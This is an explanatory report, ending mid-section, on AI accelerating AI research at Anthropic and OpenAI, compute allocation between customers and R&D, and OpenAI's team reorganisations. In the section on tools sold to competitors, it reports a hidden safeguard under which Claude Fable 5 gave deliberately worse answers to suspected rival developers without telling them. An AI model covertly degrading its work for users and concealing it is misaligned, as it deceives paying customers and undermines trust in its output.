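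Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold increase in code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, and that its employees' estimates were probably too high as well. It also had a commercial reason to publish impressive numbers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that they appeared three days after the company filed confidentially to go public. But Anthropic's paper also called for the world to have the option of pausing AI development, which suggests that pleasing investors was not its only aim.

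The S-1 goes further than the June paper. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models come to build their own successors. If he is right, the company considers research done by its models necessary for its survival.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that a later version of the filing said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety framework. The company meets that threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

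### What eight times the code is worth

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to work out how much more research an engineer gets done when code output rises eightfold. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. In a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, research output is then

output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

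If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

One objection is that code is useless without people to think of experiments and interpret them. Kwa replies that researchers wouldn't have written so much code if that were the constraint. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking, freeing all their coding time would only double their thinking time, so they could use at most twice as much code. That makes an eightfold increase hard to explain, unless much of the code is wasted.

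Some of Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code probably comes from writing more lines per task. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for this with a central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's rise to about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate of research output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Kwa has also seen METR colleagues generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa still settled on about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree.

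METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August and October 2026, where they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

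*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from this that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by 1.7 times. A simple calculation gives roughly the same figure: progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is 0.72, which makes the overall rate 1.72 times the old one. Lifland and Halstead's group, the AI Futures Project, now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down.

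That result is very sensitive to METR's choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the overall estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. With the same 80% share, 1.4 would mean an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3, and the two extremes would mean 1.1 and 2.5. Outsiders can't easily choose between these estimates because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

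Kwa's method gives a similar number. Progress depends on computing power as well as people, so Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the gain in labour is raised to the power of 0.55. If researchers get 2.5 times as much done, overall progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast. This is only modest confirmation, since both estimates start from Anthropic's data and cover different months.

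Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up progress have risen over the same period. In April, it said the effect was "well short" of doubling the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said the pace had not yet doubled, while a private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two.

### More code, fewer finished products

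Outside the labs, large gains in coding have led to much smaller gains in finished software. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases.

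Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer than comparing 180% with 30%, because the researchers did not calculate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases. Even so, the drop is steep, and they attribute it to the work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. App stores received more new apps after early 2025, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

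If finished work at Anthropic lagged behind code in the same way, eight times the code would produce about 1.9 times the results. (Coding rose 2.4 times and releases rose 1.3 times, which is about 2.4 to the power of 0.3. Raising 8 to the same power gives about 1.9.) That is below Kwa's central estimate but would still be a large gain for a research lab.

The comparison may be too harsh on the labs in one respect, because an app needs users, whereas a script is useful even if it only runs one informative experiment. The comparison fits code review better. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and it now also has Claude read every proposed change.

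### The tool that customers get

Labs sometimes do their research with models that customers don't have. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview before the company announced it, and Kwa dates the largest quarterly jump in their code output, from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level, to the quarter when they had it. METR's estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

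A lab that sells a tool for AI research also sells it to competitors. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card described a hidden safeguard. If the model classified users as developing a rival frontier system, it would give them worse answers without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. Anthropic made its product less useful to some paying customers to avoid helping rivals' research, a conflict that hardly arises with tools for lawyers or travellers.

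### Research that a program can score

Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, most of the gain may be in research that a program can score. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica doubts how far it applies to more complex work. The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, and models that learn from checkable tasks will tend to improve fastest on tests made of such tasks. The index could therefore rise faster even if other kinds of research did not speed up.

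Anthropic's studies show the same unevenness. In the test where Mythos Preview reached a 52-fold speed-up, people had set the goal and the measure of success in advance. When Claude agents carried out an open-ended safety project, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. When Anthropic repeated its next-step study on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

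A lab could drift towards research with a clear measure of success without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose AI lets a team run ten such experiments a month instead of one, but does not help with exploratory projects that lack a clear measure. Spending a month on an exploratory project used to mean giving up one experiment and now means giving up ten. A manager who values both kinds of work as much as before would still have good reason to choose fewer exploratory projects.

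Anthropic replies to part of this by arguing that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a reasonable argument that scorable work can keep making models more capable. It is less reassuring about exploratory research, because the hope of finding one of those rare ideas is a large part of the reason to fund it.

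Faster coding could also give researchers time for projects they would otherwise never start, and Anthropic says its employees are building exploratory tools for that reason. But its most detailed example of such extra work is product maintenance, in which more than 800 fixes cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic gives no figure for how much of the time saved goes to exploratory research. It says its employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Testing an idea takes very little of a person's time, but it still requires computing power, which customers also need.

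## How computing power is divided between customers and research

On any given day, a lab has a fixed number of chips to serve customers, train the next model and run experiments. Suppose it has 100 units of capacity and gives 30 to customers, 50 to training and 20 to experiments. If customers' use doubles, serving them all takes 60 units. The extra 30 would use up all the capacity set aside for experiments and a fifth of the capacity for training.

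Adding chips would solve the problem, but slowly. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed in July 2026 that it had leased about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky to Anthropic. TeraWulf will deliver it in late 2027 and early 2028.

Over a year or more, growth in a lab's total computing power can matter more than how the lab divides it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. A lab whose capacity triples can cut research's share from 70% to 50% and still give researchers more than twice as many chips. Customers and research compete most for chips when customer demand grows faster than the supply.

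Training can also reduce the cost of serving, because a lab can spend more on training to get a model that needs less computing per answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works through an example in which performance stays the same if training compute rises by 26% and serving compute falls by 37%. For a lab that starts with 200 units of training and 100 of serving, this trade raises the total:

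200 × 10^0.1 + 100 × 10^−0.2 ≈ 314.9

For a lab that starts with 150 units of computing power for training and 150 for serving, the same trade lowers the total from 300 to about 283. In this example, the total is lowest when the lab uses two units for training for every one for serving, but the best split depends on the exchange rate between the two. A busy product can lead a lab to train more, because reducing the computing power needed for each answer saves more in total when there are more answers. This training counts as R&D, though its purpose is to serve customers with less computing power.

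### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Leading labs' revenue depends on customers liking their models as well as on compute. OpenAI's run-rate went flat this autumn after a new model disappointed customers. Anjney Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, was therefore too sweeping when he argued that if the leading labs miss their revenue targets over the next few years, it will be because they can't get enough compute. podcastalpha's *Anthropic is Winning* quotes his remark with approval. Anthropic did run short of compute in 2026, however, and its response shows the main options for handling a shortage.

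A lab can keep computing power for research by limiting how much customers can use. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, which summarises an interview with Anthropic's finance chief Krishna Rao, presents Claude's usage limits as a deliberate choice to keep compute for researchers. This is the digest's interpretation, and it doesn't quote Rao saying so.

At least some limits have a simpler explanation. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another hour of Claude Code within the plan, whereas an API customer pays for every token. When chips are scarce, a lab therefore loses the least revenue by limiting subscribers. Doing so would make sense even if all the freed chips went to API customers and none to research.

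A lab could instead raise prices until demand fell, but Anthropic cut the price of Opus, its large model, when it launched Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Rao's reason, according to Podcast Digest, was that customers were giving hard problems to the cheaper Sonnet and getting worse results. Anthropic could afford the cut because the new model was more efficient to run. Customers then increased their use by far more than the price fell, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently raises total consumption of it. A cheaper model can therefore leave a lab with fewer spare chips.

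Labs can still use prices to steer customers towards work that needs less compute or can wait. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra, and Anthropic discounts batches of work that don't need an immediate answer. A lab can run those batches when it has spare chips.

Releasing a smaller model is another way to save computing power, and outsiders would find it hard to detect. A LessWrong commenter reasons in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* that because Opus 4.7 came out during Anthropic's "compute crunch", any change in its design would have made it smaller. The commenter supposes a cut from 650 billion to 400 billion active parameters (those used for each token). This would cut the cost of processing input tokens by a factor of about 1.6 and output tokens by about 1.3, while customers paid the same price.

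This is guesswork, since Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. Mowshowitz lists Opus 4.7 among the models that people disliked before Anthropic's slower third quarter, but people can dislike a model for many reasons besides its size.

Moving chips between uses depends on software. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to four kinds of chip across several cloud companies. Anthropic spent years building it. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, another summary of the Rao interview, also emphasizes fungibility, the ability to use the same chip for different jobs.

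Some computing capacity is hard to move between customers and research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own cloud customers, and Anthropic may be unable to redirect those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Large training runs are also hard to interrupt, because they need many chips working together for weeks. Small experiments are easier to postpone, so a lab that needs chips quickly is likely to take them from those experiments first.

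Finally, a lab can rent more capacity at short notice if it pays more. Chips are available to rent, since even OpenAI, probably the largest user among the labs, accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute bill, and told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

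SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power and also trains its own frontier models. SpaceX's prospectus records a deal worth $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors. If Anthropic classes that deal as short-term, it could account for up to $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion. Anthropic can leave the deal if demand falls, but SpaceX, a competitor, can also take the chips back within three months.

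### The split in Anthropic's accounts

The best public evidence on how a lab divides its compute comes from Anthropic's S-1. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reports that most of this went to R&D and that, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

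At most a third of Anthropic's $8.945 billion in compute spending, or less than $3 billion, went to serving customers. Those customers brought in $16.3 billion, so the compute to serve them cost less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. If all the rest went to R&D, Anthropic spent about $6 billion or more on R&D compute, at least twice as much as on serving.

Dylan Patel of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis gives a similar figure for serving. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes his example of a lab that spends $10 on serving capacity, earns $50 from it, and puts the profit into training. Anthropic's first-half accounts imply earnings of at least $54 for the same $10. But besides compute, Anthropic has to pay for support and sales staff, and cloud companies take a share of what their customers spend on Claude.

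Serving was far less profitable two years earlier. According to Tunguz, Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2024. Its revenue that year was $386 million, so serving would have cost about $750 million, or 30% of the $2.5 billion Epoch AI cites for its total cloud compute. These figures come from different sources and may not use the same definitions. If they are roughly right, serving took a similar share of compute in 2024 and in early 2026, while revenue per dollar spent on serving rose about tenfold.

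This is fairly strong evidence that customers had not taken over Anthropic's chips by the middle of 2026. Even if "most" means barely more than half, R&D used about $4.5 billion of compute in six months, nearly twice the company's entire compute bill for the same period of 2025. Anthropic also had an expensive alternative. If paying customers were waiting, each dollar of compute it kept for R&D could have cost it more than five dollars of immediate revenue. (The real sacrifice was probably smaller, because five dollars is an average and some of the unmet demand came from subscribers who would have paid nothing extra.)

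The exact split depends on what Anthropic counts as serving customers. Its employees use Claude to write most of the company's code, and that use could reasonably count as research or as a general business cost. Free users are also hard to classify, because they bring in no revenue and their questions can help researchers improve the next model. When the same chip serves customers by day and runs experiments at night, its rental cost has to be divided between the two uses. Reasonable choices could move the serving share by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to raise it from less than a third to a large majority.

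### The "compute efficiency" ratio

Anthropic's S-1 also reports a ratio called "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by all compute and infrastructure expense. According to Tully, the ratio rose from just under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38bn | $0.94bn | 0.40 |
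| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04bn | about $3.0bn | 0.67–0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | 1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | 2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 1.72 |

The first row is based on Parekh's (2026) calculation, in *AI*, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue at the start of 2025. The compute figures for the next three rows, and the ratio for the first quarter of 2026, are calculated from reported totals.

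Anthropic's products have paid for its research compute only since early 2026, when revenue overtook compute costs. In 2025, compute cost roughly $7.4 billion and revenue was $4.6 billion, so investors had to cover the difference, along with salaries and all other expenses. They did so in the expectation that products would eventually pay for the research compute. In the first half of 2026, revenue exceeded the entire compute bill by more than $7 billion.

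Sacra warns that the ratio is not a gross margin, because it includes spending beyond what it takes to serve customers. A lab can therefore raise it either by earning more from each chip or by doing less research. If R&D took two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter, halving R&D compute would have raised the ratio from 2.08 to about 3.1. Revenue might not have suffered until the next model came out late or disappointed customers.

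Anthropic did not raise the ratio that way. Its compute spending nearly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its revenue grew more than fivefold. But Forlini reports that the company has told investors it is focused on improving the ratio further. Once its shares trade publicly, investors will be able to judge managers every quarter by the ratio, in which research compute counts only as a cost.

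In the third quarter, the ratio fell to 1.72 as compute spending rose 78% and revenue rose 47%. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan, and the company mainly blamed expensive short-term compute.

Anthropic hasn't said how large the premium was. To keep the ratio at 2.08, the company would have had to spend about $8.15 billion on compute, $1.7 billion less than it did. If short-term compute cost about 50% more than long-term compute, that would explain the whole drop. If the premium was smaller, Anthropic was also using more compute for each dollar it earned, whether for research or for customers.

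### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published no comparable split. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to capefearadvisors, they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors. The reported figures don't show how much of the spending went to research and how much to serving customers.

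Epoch AI cites separate reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure is about $1.25 for each dollar of revenue, or a revenue-to-compute ratio of 0.80 by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's ratio was about 0.62, so OpenAI earned more revenue per dollar of compute that year.

The order has probably reversed since then. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If OpenAI's trend continued through 2026, it would spend about $49 billion on compute that year. Its revenue would be about $35 billion if its run-rate stayed flat through December, so the ratio of revenue to compute spending would be roughly 0.7. This projection could be well off, but it suggests that OpenAI still needs investors' money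 to pay for its compute, while Anthropic now covers its own with revenue from customers.

The two companies' compute bills also cover different things. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to sell Claude. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks this compute could have been as much as 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Suppose OpenAI used 40 of every 100 units of its own compute to serve customers. Including 25 units at Microsoft would raise the share used for customers from 40% to 52%. OpenAI could therefore look more devoted to research than Anthropic only because Microsoft was serving some of its users.

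Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips as well. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, nearly three-quarters as much as OpenAI. OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity, but Epoch AI also suggests other explanations, including that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and used more of the cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. If a lab runs its research on cheap chips and its products on expensive ones, research will account for a larger share of its chips than of its compute spending.

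Google DeepMind competes with other parts of Google for AI chips. Google uses some for its advertising and rents others to cloud customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI excludes the rented chips from its estimate of DeepMind's compute because DeepMind can't use them, but it isn't sure how much of the remaining compute supports Google's established businesses. A surge in demand for Claude could therefore leave DeepMind's researchers with fewer chips, even if Gemini use didn't grow.

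### What R&D compute includes

A lab that devotes a large share of its computing power to R&D is investing in future models, but its exploratory research is not necessarily protected, because R&D also includes training and testing for products. Testing whether a new version writes better reports counts as R&D. So does training a model by having it try to fix practice bugs, even though this uses chips in much the same way as answering customers.

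If Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, as Mowshowitz argues, even research not tied to a product can have a commercial purpose. A manager might approve an experiment on how models learn as part of that plan, even if the researcher who proposed it considers it exploratory.

Exploratory research's share of compute spending could also fall while its budget grows. If it took 15% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and only 7% a year later, its budget would still have risen from about $350 million to about $630 million, because total compute spending nearly quadrupled. Someone could cite these figures to argue that products crowd out research, since its share halved, or that products pay for research, since its budget grew by $280 million.

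Both would need to know what the money could buy. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so testing it properly requires a model close to the size of current ones. If the cost of a convincing experiment had doubled over that year, $630 million would have paid for fewer experiments than $350 million did before. Researchers would then have found it harder to get their ideas tested, even though the budget had grown and the lab still spent most of its compute on R&D.

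## How labs reassign staff and research budgets

Company-wide totals for computing power don't show which projects get chips or which teams a lab keeps when it reorganises. These decisions are best documented at OpenAI, because current and former employees have described them to journalists and because the company has closed or merged several teams since December 2025.

### Computing credits

To start a project, researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times that draws on ten current and former employees. Researchers at other large technology companies have to apply in much the same way.

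Several people close to OpenAI told the newspaper that executives had recently turned down many requests from researchers who didn't work on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Codex. Other researchers received too little computing power to show whether their ideas worked.

Giving a project too little computing power can hurt it as much as refusing the request. A researcher might need 1,000 units to test a new training method on a large model but get 100. That is enough only for a small model, on which the method makes no clear difference. The inconclusive result gives executives less reason to approve the next request, even though the method never had a fair test. A researcher who wants to improve an existing language model has an easier time, because the lab already has the data, trained models and benchmarks.

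Credits also let executives steer research without cancelling anything. A former senior employee said there was "some willingness to do other kinds of research" in theory, but getting resources for it was very hard. People outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens. Another person described original research at OpenAI as "quite tough" and said life outside the central teams became "increasingly political".

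A lab with too few chips has to refuse some requests for them, even if it is run purely for science. OpenAI's executives favoured language models, which earn its revenue and which its scientific leaders also consider the most promising route to general AI. Because there were both commercial and scientific reasons for this choice, outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered.

### The code red

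On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. He called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot and told employees to delay other work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The month before, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude was also getting better at coding.

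Red is the most urgent of OpenAI's three internal alert levels, above orange and yellow. The company had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Critics had found GPT-5, released that August, colder than earlier models, worse at simple tasks and too cautious. An update in November made it warmer and better at following instructions.

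Gizmodo reported that Altman's plan included temporary transfers between teams. The known delays mostly affected other products. The Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported delays to advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant, Pulse.

This makes the code red an awkward example of revenue coming before research. Most people used ChatGPT for free, and advertising was an obvious way to earn money from them. OpenAI also needed the money. According to Search Engine Land, it forecast internally that it would need roughly $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable. Altman still postponed advertising to improve ChatGPT first. The delay was short, and by March 2026 OpenAI was testing adverts in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT.

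The people who moved to ChatGPT had to put other work aside. Some of it may have been research, but no published list of delayed work includes any. The memo is good evidence that a competitor's launch can change what OpenAI's staff work on within two weeks. It may also have been one of several, since *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) refers to "rolling internal Code Reds" before the summer's leadership changes. Repeated emergencies, even brief ones, disrupt a two-year project more than a two-month one.

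### Why Jerry Tworek and Tom Cunningham left

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He had joined when the company had about 30 employees, and helped build GPT-4, ChatGPT and its first coding models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he was also in the core group behind the reasoning models o1 and o3. The 2025 Codex agent, the company's main coding product, ran on a version of o3. Tworek told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

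One such subject was continuous learning. Today's models learn during training and then stop. A coding agent that works out on Monday how a company's software fits together has to work it out again on Tuesday, unless someone has saved notes for it to read. A model that learned continuously would update itself from each day's work, but it is hard to add new knowledge without damaging what the model already knows.

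People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he asked for more computing power and staff, OpenAI's leaders refused, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. Those are scientific reasons, so a lab with no customers could have made the same decision.

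Tworek himself gives more weight to commercial pressure. He discussed his exit on the Core Memory podcast episode *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, recorded within days of his leaving. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises his argument that a company no longer has room for risky fundamental research once it puts user growth and similar metrics first, and that labs have to look strong all the time to keep their users and justify the cost of their chips. Asked about adverts in ChatGPT, Tworek replied, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models."

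He also gives explanations that have less to do with products. Each team at a large lab has fixed responsibilities, so a project that needs several teams is hard to start. Pay is so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail, so they choose work with quicker results. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had recently dropped a holding period on new employees' shares, which might make some of them bolder.

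Tworek had also stopped expecting that scaling up reinforcement learning, the method behind his reasoning models, would lead directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By January he thought AGI would require continuous learning and better perception of images and sound as well, though he still expected it by 2029. If he had kept his earlier view, he would have had little reason to ask OpenAI for anything different.

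Tworek thinks that all the major labs are improving the same technology and selling products that most users can't tell apart. Yet he singled out Anthropic for praise because it had built remarkable coding agents with less computing power and a smaller team than its competitors. Concentrating on a few things probably helped Anthropic do that, but it would also leave little room for the research Tworek wanted.

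Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in 2025 and suggested that the company was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted it. A generous supply of credits would not have helped, because economic studies need few chips. A company that sells AI has a stake in what its economists find. For instance, a study showing that its tools replaced workers could alarm politicians and some customers. METR's staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, lists him as a member of the evaluation group's technical staff who works on how to measure AI capabilities.

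The third person named by the Financial Times, Andrea Vallone, worked on safety policy and went to Anthropic.

### Mark Chen's reply

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term, foundational research remained central to the company and "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He pointed to hundreds of "bottom-up" projects on long-term questions that went beyond any one product. He also argued that products improve the science, because real-world use of research brings faster feedback and more rigour. He added that OpenAI had never been more confident in its long-term plan, which leads towards an automated researcher.

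Chen and his critics could both be right. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power, for example, it could give 60 to foundational research, with 54 of those going to better ways of building and training language models and the other six shared among 300 smaller projects. Foundational research would then have most of the computing power, and hundreds of bottom-up projects would be under way. But each of those projects would get an average of 0.02 units, and someone who needed two units to test a new kind of model would be asking for 100 times that.

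Chen's claim also depends heavily on what counts as "foundational", since the word can cover years of work on language models that also leads to the next release. Even work on an automated researcher overlaps with products, because such a system would need many of the skills that OpenAI already sells in Codex. The claim is about a total, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures behind it.

The employees' evidence has a different weakness. People who quit, or who talk to journalists about their employer, are more likely than their colleagues to have lost an argument over resources. Even if executives approved nine requests out of ten, a reporter could find several unhappy people among those they refused. These accounts can show that executives refused some requests and which subjects suffered, but not how common refusals were.

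People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered them less relevant to ChatGPT. OpenAI announced Sora's closure the following month, which supports this part of their account.

A former employee defended the choice by saying that OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because Google and Anthropic were widely thought to have stronger models. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thought this fear was misplaced. She believed the company's real advantage was the habits of its hundreds of millions of users, which would last longer than a lead in research. If so, OpenAI could have done more exploratory work without losing them. This autumn's flat run-rate after GPT-6.2 suggests that she was too optimistic, at least about customers who pay by usage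 and can switch.

### The closure of Sora

In mid-March 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told employees to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) cites CNBC for the remark. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora.

OpenAI presented the first Sora model in early 2024 and released a separate app in September 2025, hoping to build a social network around short AI videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but by January downloads had dropped 45%. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora's videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That deal ended with the app, before any money changed hands.

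Sora used a lot of computing power and made no profit. It also exposed OpenAI to copyright disputes and to complaints about fake videos of public figures, which the company had reason to settle before selling shares. Simo gave staff another reason in an internal note, which Thurrott quotes from the Wall Street Journal. She wrote that OpenAI had spread its work across "too many apps and stacks", which was slowing it down and lowering quality.

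The app was a product, so closing it doesn't show that products are crowding out research. The closure could have helped researchers by freeing chips that had been making videos for the public. OpenAI hasn't disclosed where those chips went. Given Simo's instructions, they most likely went to coding and business products and to training the models behind them.

OpenAI initially kept Sora's research team. A spokesperson told Axios that the team would continue to work on "world simulation", in which a model learns how objects move and affect each other, to help develop robots. But Bill Peebles, who had led the research, left within a month, and by November OpenAI had changed its approach to building robots.

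### Robotics, twice

OpenAI has closed a robotics team twice. In November, Shao (2026) reported the second closure in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. The researchers joined the main research organisation under Chen, and staff who worked on hardware and applied robotics joined the product side.

OpenAI said its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robotics on models like Sora, which need some grasp of the physical world to make realistic videos. Since then, according to the company, general models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI therefore moved the researchers to the teams that build those models, which it said would speed up progress. It is still developing a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to show in public in 2027.

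Guanya Shi, who studies robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted the decision similarly. He suggested that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem" and thought general models could handle it much as they already handle coding or legal work.

Financial pressure may also have influenced the decision. Shao reports that OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter. If that was the third quarter, when revenue was about $10 billion, the company spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The decision also seems to have been made quickly. OpenAI had reserved a booth at a leading robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty.

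The first closure came in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI shut down its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later said that there was too little data from robots and that other methods were a more efficient route to general AI. The company shifted more and more of its effort to language models.

OpenAI was already dropping other research in favour of language models when it had hardly any customers. A lab that thinks it has found the right method has a scientific reason to abandon the alternatives, and products give it a financial reason as well. OpenAI reversed its 2020 decision in 2024, when it rebuilt its robotics team and began working with Figure, a robotics startup. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI.

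### OpenAI for Science and 722 manuscripts

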